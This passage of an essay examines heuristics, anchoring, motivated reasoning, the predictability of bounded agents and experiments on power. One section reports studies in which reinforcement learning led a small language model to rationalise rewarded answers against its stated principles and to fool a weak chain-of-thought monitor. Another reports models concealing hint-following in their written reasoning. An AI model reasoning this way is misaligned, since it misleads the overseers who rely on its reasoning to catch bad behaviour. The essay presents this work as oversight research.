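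These results cast doubt on the view that human shortcuts are just defects that a better-designed mind would lack. They also make it unwise to infer from a list of laboratory biases that people reason badly in daily life. Lieder and Griffiths note that researchers have explained several apparent errors, including some common logical fallacies, as the result of people using strategies adapted to environments unlike the laboratory task.

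But this defence holds only while the rule fits its setting, and settings change. If the restaurant moves across the river and its average is now 20 minutes above the town's, the squared error of the simple rule rises from 36 to 400. Two deliveries from the new address would give a better estimate. An airline that used the nine-month rule during a long travel ban would class nearly all its passengers as inactive. A rule that uses little information may well leave out the information that would reveal the change. Someone who always guesses the town average doesn't look at the restaurant's delivery times, so won't notice that they have gone up.

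This limits what we can infer about a bounded agent's safety from its good record. A shortcut's success over several years is evidence that it suits the conditions of those years, but safety also depends on what the agent does in conditions it has not yet met. Gigerenzer's argument gives no reason to expect a simple rule to keep working there, and he would presumably want to know what the new environment was like.

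### The price of thinking

The resource-rational account of anchoring defends human error differently. On this account, anchored estimates are less accurate than they could be because improving them would take more time and mental effort.

Suppose a person's first guess is 40 units too low, and each further step of thought removes a fifth of the remaining error. After $n$ steps the error is $40\times 0.8^n$. If each unit of error costs one point and each step of thinking costs $c$ points, the total cost is

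$$C(n)=40\times 0.8^{n}+cn$$

The first step removes 8 units of error, the second 6.4, the third 5.12, and so on. It makes sense to keep thinking as long as the next step removes enough error to outweigh the effort it takes. If the effort of each step counts as much as 1 unit of error, the best plan is to stop after 10 steps, because the tenth removes about 1.07 units and the eleventh would remove only 0.86. The remaining error is about 4.3. If the effort counts as much as 4 units, the best plan is to stop after 4 steps, with an error of about 16.4.

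| Steps | Remaining error | Total cost at price 1 | Total cost at price 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 32.5 |
| 4 | 16.4 | 20.4 | **32.4** |
| 5 | 13.1 | 18.1 | 33.1 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 14.4 | 41.4 |
| 10 | 4.3 | **14.3** | 44.3 |
| 11 | 3.4 | 14.4 | 47.4 |

In both cases the final answer is too low, because the person started too low and stopped before reaching the true value. Someone who started 40 units too high would end up too high by the same amount. An observer would see estimates leaning towards the starting point and call this anchoring bias, although each person had followed the best available plan. The bias is a by-product of the effort that thinking takes. If that effort rose above 8, thinking would not be worthwhile at all, and if thinking took very little effort, as it may for a computer, the bias would nearly vanish.

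Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, made this argument with a more realistic model, in which the mind improves its estimate by drawing a chain of random samples. The early samples depend heavily on the starting point. Waiting until that influence wears off gives a more accurate estimate, but a decent one is often available much sooner, so the best plan may be to stop while the estimate is still biased.

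If this is why people anchor, they should adjust further when the penalty for errors is higher and less when the penalty for taking time is higher. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this by asking people online to predict when a commuter would catch a bus. Participants first studied ten past departures so that they had similar knowledge. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error. The time penalty cut the average adjustment from 50.7% of the distance between the starting guess and the correct answer to 31.0%. The error penalty raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%. This analysis covered only 24 people, and the researchers had to infer the starting guesses. In a second experiment they supplied the anchors themselves, and the time penalty again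 reduced adjustment, from 37.2% to 28.2%.

In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) ran four studies with 898 people, after publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans. They found no sign that people with less time stay closer to an anchor. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number that was far too high or far too low. The anchors had a large effect, about 1,570 kilometres on average, but it was not significantly larger for people who had two minutes for the whole task than for people with unlimited time. The researchers also doubt that the bus experiment measures anchoring in the usual sense, because its task is so different from the classic ones.

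The negative result has weaknesses too. In the river study, people under the time limit took about half as long in total, but most answered only 12 to 17 of the 30 questions, so they spent roughly as long on each river as the others did. They also did not report feeling more time pressure. Anchoring was absent or inconsistent in two of the four studies, which left little for time pressure to strengthen. Participants got no reward for accuracy, so they had little reason to spend extra time adjusting. Someone who has no idea how long the Murrumbidgee is might not get any closer with another minute to think. The calculation shows that a bias can arise when people sensibly limit how much they think, and the bus experiments suggest that this sometimes happens. It is still unknown how much ordinary anchoring arises this way.

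### Predictable, harmful, exploitable

Even if an error results from a good trade-off, other people may still have reason to worry about it. It helps to ask separately whether the error is predictable, whether it does harm, and whether someone else can exploit it.

In the disease problem, the bias makes behaviour predictable only for someone who knows what triggered it. An observer who knows that a student read the version about lives saved can bet on the certain option and be right 72% of the time. An observer who doesn't know which version the student read can do little better than a coin toss, since about 47% of all the students chose the certain option. Without the framing effect, an observer could predict a student's answer to one version from their answer to the other, so in this case the bias makes prediction harder.

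Anchoring is similar. A group that sees a high number will very likely give higher estimates than a group that sees a low one. It is much harder to predict how strongly a particular person will respond, partly because the usual measures of individual susceptibility are unreliable, as Röseler and colleagues point out.

Some errors do much more harm than others. In the disease problem, both programmes save 200 lives on average, so a student who switches between them is inconsistent but causes no extra deaths on average. Other framing effects leave people worse off. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at once. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Each preference looks reasonable on its own, and 73% of people held both. But together the popular choices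 amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while the two rejected options amount to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The popular combination is worse by $10 either way. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the combined versions, all of them chose the better one. Another group made much the same mistake as the first when they faced a modified version of the two separate choices with real money.

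When the stakes are larger, a bias can hurt people who had no part in the decision. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman argue that anchoring leads people to underestimate the risk of failure in complex systems such as nuclear reactors. People start from the small chance that any one part fails and don't adjust enough for the number of parts. If a machine has 100 essential parts, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. An engineer who anchors on the 1% could approve a dangerous machine in good faith. Moore and Healy list wars, strikes and stock-market bubbles among the events that researchers have attributed partly to overconfidence.

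To exploit a bias, someone must know about it and control what triggers it. In the double choice, a dealer could offer customers a sure $240 in exchange for the $1,000 gamble and, without lying, gain an average of $10 from each one who accepted. Someone selling a house can use anchoring by setting a high asking price. Röseler and colleagues cite studies in which arbitrary or uninformative numbers shifted judges' decisions, experts' estimates of house prices and the outcomes of negotiations, so professional experience is not a reliable defence.

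An AI that shared these biases, as language models seem to do in part, would be open to the same tricks. Its mistakes would be most predictable to whoever chose the wording of its instructions or the first number it saw. This may be convenient for a responsible owner, but it makes the AI less safe if that person is a fraudster.

### Can an observer predict a bounded agent?

The general claim that bounded agents are easier to predict now has a mathematical test. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can work out about an agent's choices in a new situation after watching it in familiar ones. The agent chooses whatever it expects to score best according to its internal model of the world. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, but not the model.

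In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. The observer has perfect records, and the AI knows exactly what each treatment does in the patients it has seen. Doctors then start using the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the old records equally well but lead to opposite choices for the new patients. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

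Sometimes the observer can do better. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the agent expects one option to outscore another in the new situation, on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1. The observer doesn't know $\Delta$, but can calculate the smallest value it could have under any internal model consistent with the records. If the agent always picks the best option, the observer can rule out the inferior one whenever

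$$\min \Delta>0$$

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one option, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the option ruled out is the dangerous one. In the medical example, the minimum is −0.4 for one treatment over the other and −0.8 the other way round, so the observer can't rule out either.

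They then consider a bounded agent, which maximises only approximately and can't reliably tell apart two options with nearly equal scores. Now the observer can rule out an option only if another beats it by more than a margin $\lambda$:

$$\min \Delta>\lambda$$

Suppose a bounded agent is certain to reject an option only when another beats it by at least 0.1. An observer can then predict the agent's exact choice only if one option beats all the others by that margin. If the observer can prove only that the agent values a safe treatment at least 0.05 more than a dangerous one, the agent might still choose the dangerous treatment, whereas a perfect maximiser with the same values would not. Any option the observer can rule out for the bounded agent, they can also rule out for the maximiser, but the reverse doesn't hold. In this model, boundedness never makes an agent more predictable and often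 makes it less so.

Errors in the agent's beliefs also make prediction harder. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the medical AI's beliefs about the old patients to be slightly wrong, the two minimum values fell from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88, so an observer would need stronger evidence before ruling anything out.

A defender of bounded agents could fairly object that the margin $\lambda$ describes only a vague sloppiness, whereas human errors have known patterns. Simon's house seller, who accepts the first offer above $15,000, is bounded but completely predictable to anyone who knows the threshold and the order of the offers. If the offers are $14,000, $16,000 and $25,000, the seller will take $16,000. But this prediction requires knowing a lot about the seller. Psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that, as Lieder and Griffiths complain, it is often hard to predict which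 one a person will use in a new situation. Someone who knew only that the seller used some heuristic could predict the choice no more precisely than the margin allows.

The defender's better reply is that observers are bounded too. The limits that Bellot and colleagues prove come from a shortage of data and don't account for the computation needed to make a prediction. An observer with a laptop may be able to retrace an agent's reasoning if it takes four steps, but not if it takes four billion. In practice, a simple agent could therefore be easier to predict than a powerful one, if the observer knows the steps. That is a reason to build AI whose reasoning people can follow, but such AI need not resemble a human mind. A short program with a published rule would be easier to follow than a person, whose steps of thought are mostly hidden even from that person.

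## Motivated reasoning: thinking in the service of a wanted conclusion

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered towards a conclusion the reasoner wants, whatever the evidence. It differs from anchoring, where people usually have no stake in the answer. People who saw the wheel of fortune stop at 65, for example, had no reason to hope that there were more African countries in the United Nations.

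Suppose the seller of a house tells a buyer that the roof is sound, but the beams are rotten. The seller may have inspected the roof carefully and missed the rot, which is an honest error. They may have had time to check only four of the thirty beams, which is a limit on what they could process. They may know about the rot and be lying. A fourth possibility is motivated reasoning, in which the seller notices some dark patches, remembers that old timber often darkens, decides not to lift the insulation, and comes to believe sincerely that the roof is fine.

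The buyer hears the same sentence in all four cases. One way to tell them apart is to change what the person wants while keeping the evidence the same. If the motivated seller had been buying the house, they would probably have called a surveyor about the same dark patches. An honest error or a shortage of time would affect a buyer and a seller in much the same way, and a liar would change their story but not their belief. Many experiments on motivated reasoning use some version of this comparison.

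### How people build a case for what they want to believe

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. People with a directional goal can't believe that answer at will. According to Kunda, they try to construct a justification that would persuade "a dispassionate observer", and draw the conclusion only if they succeed.

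People who want to reach a certain conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that support it. A student who wants to believe that she will do well at university may recall more of her successes than her failures, and work out a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that her search was one-sided, or that with a different wish she might have built the opposite case from the same memories. But if she had failed every exam she ever took, she would probably have to accept that she was unlikely to do well.

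In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who wanted to disbelieve a scientific study reported fewer strengths in its methods. People were also more likely to apply the law of large numbers, which makes bigger samples more trustworthy, when doing so supported the conclusion they wanted. Critics in the 1970s had argued that such results could be explained without wishes, because people might find a flattering conclusion plausible given what they already believed. Kunda replies partly with physiological evidence. People who freely agree to argue for a view they reject often move towards that view afterwards, apparently to avoid feeling foolish. The shift disappears when they have taken a tranquilliser, which shouldn't make much difference to a purely intellectual inference. Kunda concedes that the evidence for biased memory search is mostly indirect.

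Wanting a conclusion may bias people's reasoning only by affecting which question they ask. People testing an idea tend to look for cases that fit it, even if they don't care whether it is true. In one experiment, people read about somebody's behaviour and later judged whether that person suited a particular job. Those considering the person for a job suited to an extravert recalled more outgoing behaviour than those considering the person for a job suited to an introvert. Similarly, somebody who hopes to be healthy may ask "Am I healthy?" and then look mainly for evidence that they are. This would explain why telling people to be objective about a study they disliked had no effect, while the bias disappeared when they were asked how they would have judged the study if it had found the opposite.

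### Does more ability cure it?

More thought may not correct motivated reasoning, because someone who wants a particular answer may spend the extra thought on attacking unwelcome evidence. They may ask whether the method was faulty, then whether the researcher was incompetent, then whether the results were weak. Kunda reports that people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and anchored less, but these people had no reason to prefer any particular answer.

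A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a person can check a question up to $n$ times, and each check independently gives the right answer 80% of the time. A fair-minded person makes all $n$ checks and goes with the majority. A motivated person stops at the first check that gives the answer they want, and accepts the unwelcome answer only if all $n$ checks give it. When the truth is unwelcome, the motivated person ends up wrong with probability

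$$1-0.8^n$$

| Checks allowed | Fair-minded person is wrong | Motivated person is wrong when the truth is unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 49% |
| 5 | 6% | 67% |
| 11 | 1% | 91% |

Extra checks help the first person but badly mislead the second. In the top row, the wish makes no difference because there is no chance to check again, and a defender of bounded minds could cite this. But the example assumes that each check is honest, whereas Kunda's student goes wrong in choosing what to remember. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether ability makes real people better or worse.

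Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each person then saw one table of invented results and had to say what it showed. Some tables were about a new cream for skin rashes, and others were about cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives the figures for a gun-control version:

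| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

In the table, crime increased in 75% of cities with gun control (223 of 298) and 84% of cities without it (107 of 128), so the cities with gun control did better. At a glance, gun control looks bad because 223 is by far the largest number. Across all versions, 59% of participants got the answer wrong.

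With the skin cream, numerate people did much better, and politics made no meaningful difference. With the gun ban, people did better when the correct answer suited their politics. In the researchers' statistical model, this gap was 25 percentage points among people who answered three of the nine numeracy questions correctly, and 45 points among those who answered seven. Kahan and colleagues infer that numerate people did the harder calculation mainly when the quick answer was unwelcome, and stopped at the quick answer when they liked it, much like the motivated person in the calculation above.

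Kahan and colleagues deny that motivated reasoning is a form of bounded rationality. One citizen's opinion about gun control has practically no effect on crime, but a citizen can lose friends, trust and even work by holding an opinion their group rejects. Each person can therefore benefit from reasoning towards their own group's view, although everyone suffers when all groups do this. If Kahan and colleagues were also right about numeracy, the fault would get worse as ability grew.

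That second part has replicated poorly. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, ran a preregistered replication, meaning they published their plan in advance. The original team had blamed earlier failed replications on small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues used 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel that one of the original researchers accepted as suitable. They used the same numbers in the table and covered five topics, including gun control, health care and illegal immigration.

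People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved their accuracy by about the same amount whether or not the answer was welcome. On gun control, the original topic, the bias was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. That difference is in the opposite direction from the original finding, but it was not statistically significant.

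Stagnaro and colleagues list one earlier independent replication that succeeded, in Australia, six that failed and three with mixed results. One of the failures, *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017), found motivated reasoning in general but no extra bias among the numerate. The count depends somewhat on definitions. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) reported reproducing the effect in 746 Western Europeans but found no greater polarisation among the most numerate, and Stagnaro and colleagues class it as a failure.

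Even the basic bias doesn't appear everywhere. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found no sign of it among 1,114 Democrats and Republicans in scenarios about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Where it does appear, it may come partly from prior beliefs rather than from what people wanted. When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for prior beliefs, the gap shrank only from 9.3 to 8.1 points.

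*Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that easing a mental limit can reduce motivated reasoning. British participants saw a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism in German towns. Among those who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism, 64% answered correctly when the right answer suited their views and 31% when it didn't. When participants then saw the same table with the percentages already worked out, the figures were 64% and 62%. Among those who scored low, the gap fell only from 19 points to 13. No comparison group saw the table twice without help, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In an earlier experiment, written instructions for the calculation reduced the bias only slightly.

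Many of these studies still find the bias, but they do not find that ability makes it worse. Numerate people are more accurate in general, but they are still more accurate about welcome facts than unwelcome ones. This is less alarming than Kahan and colleagues' result, but it gives no reason to expect that greater ability will remove the bias.

Cognitive ability doesn't seem to help people notice their own biases either. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), West, Meserve and Stanovich asked people how prone they and others were to classic errors such as anchoring and framing. People tended to see these errors as more common in others, a pattern known as the bias blind spot. It was no smaller among people with higher cognitive ability, and if anything slightly larger. People without the blind spot were also no better at avoiding the errors. An able person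 who claims to be less biased than average could therefore be right, but even a clever person's assurance that they reasoned fairly is weak evidence that they did.

### Reasoning as a way to persuade others

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge others' arguments. This would explain why people reason one-sidedly when they make their own case, much as a defence lawyer does her job properly by collecting only the evidence for her client. On this theory, people are more demanding when they listen, so discussion corrects the errors. For example, only about one person in ten working alone solves a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, but groups usually solve it after talking it through.

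If Mercier and Sperber are right, human reasoning works as well as it does partly because other people argue back. An AI that argued the way humans do, but worked alone or among identical copies of itself, might be just as one-sided and go uncorrected. The same could happen to a powerful person whom nobody dares to contradict.

One objection to Mercier and Sperber is that people also reason carefully when there is nobody to persuade. Kunda describes a study in which participants tried to work out what influenced a man's decisions about whom to date. Those who expected to date him used more accurate and more complex methods than those who didn't, presumably because they wanted to know what to expect. Mercier and Sperber can answer that a faculty that evolved for one purpose may also serve others. But the more purposes it serves, the less we can infer from its origin about how biased it will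 be on a given occasion.

### Language models that argue for the rewarded answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers hope to catch bad behaviour by having a person or another model read it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested what happens to this reasoning when a model's instructions conflict with its training. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

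There were five settings. One rewarded answers that complied with harmful requests. The other four rewarded one side of a simple choice, such as a safe option over a risky one or an immediate payoff over a larger delayed one. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and training pushed it towards the best-scoring answer and away from the worst. After up to ten rounds, the model got new questions along with written principles requiring the opposite of what training had rewarded.

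As training went on, the models followed the principles less and less, and their reasoning increasingly twisted those principles to fit the rewarded answer. One model, instructed to seek the greatest long-term benefit, chose the immediate payoff and played down the larger one, saying "I may not even need it in a year". A model trained to prefer safe options argued for safety against its instructions, while a model trained to prefer risky options argued for risk. The two began as the same model and faced the same kind of question. Only the reward differed, so the reward explains why they argued for opposite choices.

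To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate how genuine the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the two researchers also rated 50 examples by hand, and these ratings matched the model's exactly in 27 cases and to within one point in 46. They also used the original small model as a monitor. In a growing number of cases, it correctly flagged a violation when it saw only the final answer, but approved the same answer when it also read the reasoning. The more capable model was fooled in at most 2 of 60 cases. Using a weak overseer therefore has a practical drawback, since a bad argument only has to persuade the overseer.

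Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model. Their main prompt also asked the model what it thought the right answer was before taking it through the principles, which may have encouraged rationalisation. When they instead told the model to follow the principles rigorously, it complied more often, but compliance still fell over training in most settings.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs of rationalisation inside the model. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that an expert favours answer A, and counted a response as motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer. They then excluded the cases where the written reasoning mentioned the hint, and trained a probe, a program that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the switches.

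The probe could do this to some extent before the model had written any reasoning. Given one motivated case and one other case, it ranked the motivated one higher 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Once the reasoning was complete, a probe detected motivated cases better than a separate language model that read the whole text. In one test, a probe identified the hinted answer from the model's internal activity with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. This pattern would fit a model that settled on an answer early and then wrote a justification for it. But a probe detects only a correlation, and Mirtaheri and Belkin don't know whether the activity it reads helps to cause the switch.

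The models followed hints least often on algebra problems and most often on common-sense questions. If Kunda's account is right, people should show the same pattern, because it is harder to make a plausible case for a wrong sum than for a wrong opinion.

The term "motivated reasoning" fits the structure of what happened in Howe and Carroll's experiment. The training reward, rather than the evidence or the instructions, fixed the conclusion, much as a wish does in a person, and the argument followed. But nothing in the experiment shows that the model wanted anything, felt uneasy about its answer or deceived itself, and there is no counterpart to the tranquilliser. The term fits Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment more loosely. A model that changes its answer after reading an expert's opinion may be treating that opinion as evidence, as a sensible person might. Its written reasoning is still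 misleading, because it presents the answer as the model's independent conclusion.

Howe and Carroll also distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written text doesn't reflect the process that produced the answer. In motivated reasoning, the text could accurately record a biased process. Getting models to report their reasoning more honestly would therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

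### Why a limit on computation doesn't repair it

On the resource-rational account, anchoring should shrink as thinking takes less time and effort. There is no similar reason to expect motivated reasoning to shrink, because the reasoner directs the extra thought towards the wanted conclusion. Mirtaheri and Belkin point out that a model given more computation may use it to justify an answer it has already reached. Limiting computation doesn't solve the problem either, since the less numerate Americans in these experiments also favoured welcome answers, and the models that rationalised were small.

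Gustafsson and colleagues' result is a partial exception, since sparing people a calculation did make them less biased. But it worked by making the evidence so plain that it left little room to argue. This requires that a few percentages can settle the question and that someone trustworthy calculates them. These conditions rarely hold when people are deciding whether a rule applies to their own case, or whether a profitable product is safe enough to sell.

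Giving an AI a human-sized memory would not fix motivated reasoning, and neither would giving it a vast one. More promising repairs would change what the training rewards, make the system consider the opposite conclusion, or bring in a critic with different interests. A house buyer's surveyor, for example, may be no smarter than the seller but has less reason to overlook rotten beams, because the fee is the same either way.

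## What power does to people in experiments

A house seller who overlooks rotten beams can do only limited damage, because the buyer can hire a surveyor or walk away. People under someone else's power often can't get an independent check or leave. Power is the discretion and means to impose one's will on others who can't do the same back. A landlord has it over a tenant who can't afford to move, and a manager has it over staff who need a good reference.

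If powerful people behave worse than others, there are at least three possible reasons. Power may change people, so that a considerate nurse becomes callous after a few years of running the ward. It may reveal what people were already like, because a selfish person with power gets more chances to be selfish. Or people disposed to abuse power may try harder to get it.

The right remedy depends on why people with power abuse it. If abusers seek power, an employer could solve much of the problem by screening them out. If power corrupts nearly everyone, screening would do little. If power reveals character, screening would work only if the employer could learn how candidates would use power before they had any.

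Observing people who already have power can't easily show whether power changed them. Suppose 10% of people are inclined to abuse power, and they seek powerful jobs three times as often as everyone else. If all applicants are equally likely to succeed, they will get a quarter of those jobs, since 30/(30 + 90) = 0.25. They would then be two and a half times as common among office-holders as in the population, even though power had not changed anybody.

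Experimenters avoid this problem by giving power to people at random. Those who get it are then, on average, like those who don't, so a difference in their conduct must come from the power. Researchers can rarely make this comparison with data from real organisations, because companies don't choose their chief executives at random. Random assignment still doesn't show whether power changes people's inclinations or lets them act on ones they already had. For example, a clerk who steals on the first day with the key to the safe may have been willing to steal before getting it.

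### Leaders who set their own pay

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people power over real money. In their first study, they recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and picked 162 of them at random as leaders. Each leader decided once how much to pay themselves and their followers, who sat in the same room and had no say. Leaders had either one follower or three, and either three options or four.

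| Option | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Even split | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Harmful | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very harmful (four-option version only) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

A hundred points were worth $5.60. Under both harmful options, the leader gained 5 points for every 6 that the followers lost between them, so the group's total fell. The instructions did not describe any option as harmful. The students were anonymous, so nobody could punish a greedy leader afterwards.

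Leaders with one follower and three options had a predicted probability of 0.39 of choosing a harmful option. The probability was 0.61 with three followers, 0.59 with a fourth option, and 0.78 with both. Leaders were randomly assigned to these conditions, so differences in cognitive limits can't explain why the last group was twice as likely as the first to choose a harmful option.

Bendahan and colleagues explain the result with a model of a leader who likes money but dislikes breaking social norms. The leader chooses how far to go in taking from the followers, which the model calls $x$. The leader's satisfaction is

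$$U(x)=L+\ell x-c(p)\max(x-n,\,0)$$

Here $L$ is what the leader starts with, $\ell$ is the money gained from each further step, and $n$ is the furthest point the norm allows. Each step beyond $n$ causes the leader discomfort $c(p)$, which depends on the leader's power $p$. The central assumption is that this discomfort falls as power rises, because powerful people pay less attention to norms and to how their decisions affect others.

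Suppose each step earns the leader 5 points. A leader with little power, who feels discomfort equal to losing 7 points for each step past the norm, would lose 2 points overall by taking one and so stops at the norm. If more power reduces that discomfort to 4 points, each further step gains the leader 1 point, and the leader takes as much as the rules allow. In this version of the model, a modest loss of scruples can move a leader from stopping at the norm to taking the maximum. Bendahan and colleagues point out that the model is simplified, because it treats every step past the norm as equally painful. If each step hurt more than the last, a leader might pass the norm but stop short of the maximum.

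### What leaders said and what they did

A student who takes the extra money might think that leaders deserve it. To account for this, Bendahan and colleagues began their second study by asking 270 students what a responsible leader should choose, before anyone knew who would lead. About 81% picked the default, 16% the even split and only 3.3% the harmful option. The researchers announced these results to everyone before the game started.

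They then analysed the choices of 168 leaders, who each made fifteen decisions in three stages of five. All began with one follower and three options. A randomly chosen 72 got two more followers in the second stage and a very harmful fourth option in the third. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout. Leaders earned a substantial $59 on average.

The following table gives the predicted chance that a leader would choose a harmful option in all five rounds of a stage.

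| Stage | Leaders who gained power | Leaders who did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same power for everyone) | 20% | 14% |
| 2 (two extra followers) | 25% | 13% |
| 3 (very harmful option added) | 39% | 15% |

The leaders whose power stayed the same did not get worse, so practice alone doesn't explain the change. Most of the increase came with the extra option. The increase after leaders got more followers was small and not quite statistically significant.

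Leaders also broke their own stated rules for how a responsible leader should act. Among those who had not recommended the harmful option, 81% of the leaders who gained power chose it at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53% of those with only a single follower.

Bendahan and colleagues had expected honest people to resist the effect of power. The students had filled in a personality questionnaire that measured honesty several weeks earlier. Those who scored high made fewer harmful choices at first, but the researchers found no sign that power affected them less. Honesty clearly didn't make people immune, though it may still help somewhat, since an experiment with 168 leaders could miss a moderate protective effect.

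The researchers also measured testosterone in saliva. Power increased harmful choices in leaders with low and high testosterone, but the effect was more than twice as large in leaders well above the average as in those well below it. The testosterone finding is weaker than the one about power because the researchers didn't assign testosterone at random. Men had over five times as much of it as women. The analysis adjusted for sex, but people with high testosterone may differ from others in ways the study didn't measure.

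### Did power change the leaders?

Both studies show that giving people more power caused more harm. They don't show that the leaders' characters or scruples changed. A leader might be willing to break a norm for 100 points but not for less. This leader would turn down the harmful option, which pays an extra 50, but accept the very harmful fourth option, which pays an extra 150, so adding the fourth option would increase the harm even though the leader's scruples stayed the same.

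Extra followers could have a similar effect. The harmful option takes 60 points from a single follower, but only 20 from each of three. A leader who would never take more than 30 points from anybody would therefore refuse it with one follower and accept it with three, while holding the same principles. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare it to a politician who steals a large sum by taking very little from each taxpayer. They suggest an experiment that would come closer to testing whether the leader changes. The leader would keep the same choices towards one follower while gaining other followers and options elsewhere. If the leader then treated the original follower worse, changed opportunities could not explain it.

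In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) repeated the first study with some changes and analysed the choices of 149 leaders at another European university. The table compares the share of these leaders who chose a harmful option with the chances predicted in the original study.

| Followers | Options | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
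| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

The extra option again led to more harm, but the extra followers made no clear difference. The leaders were also less greedy overall, possibly because Giurge and colleagues had them think through three moral dilemmas between learning about their power and deciding on the payments.

Those dilemmas provide some evidence that power affects how people think. Leaders with three followers gave less weight to principles such as justice and the common good, scoring about 7 points lower on a measure where the average was 39. The dilemmas were unrelated to the payments, so these leaders could not earn more by reasoning differently. Giurge and colleagues found only tentative signs that this shift in reasoning led to greedier choices.

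The effect of the extra option was not very robust either. Giurge and colleagues had excluded fourteen leaders because their sessions were too small to keep everyone anonymous. When they included these leaders, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that leaders who can tell who their followers are may be less willing to take from them. If so, these leaders held back partly because of their situation, not their character.

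### The accelerator and the brakes

The best-known general theory of power would predict both greedier leaders and more generous ones. *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) argues that powerful people have more rewards and freedom, which leads them to pursue what they want (approach). Powerless people face more threats, punishment and social constraints, which leads them to hold back (inhibition).

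The theory therefore predicts that people with power will feel better, notice rewards more, think more automatically and act with less restraint. People without power should feel worse, watch for threats, think more carefully and keep themselves in check. For example, a junior doctor who thinks a colleague is making a mistake may worry about the consequences and stay silent, while a head of department with the same opinion says so. The same lack of restraint could also lead them to shout at a nurse.

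Pike and Galinsky (2020), in *Power leads to action because it releases the psychological brakes on action*, argue that power mainly removes the things that stop people from acting. In their account, powerful people see failure as less likely and less painful, find it harder to see other people's views, and are less easily distracted. Power therefore needn't give people new desires, because it makes them freer to act on the ones they have.

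*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) led by Tyler Sabey, combined 1,712 results from 813 samples with 269,534 participants. It supports the theory of Keltner and colleagues. Power was more strongly related to approach than to inhibition, which is some evidence against the view that power works mostly by reducing inhibition. Power seemed to influence behaviour largely through people's emotions and less through their thinking.

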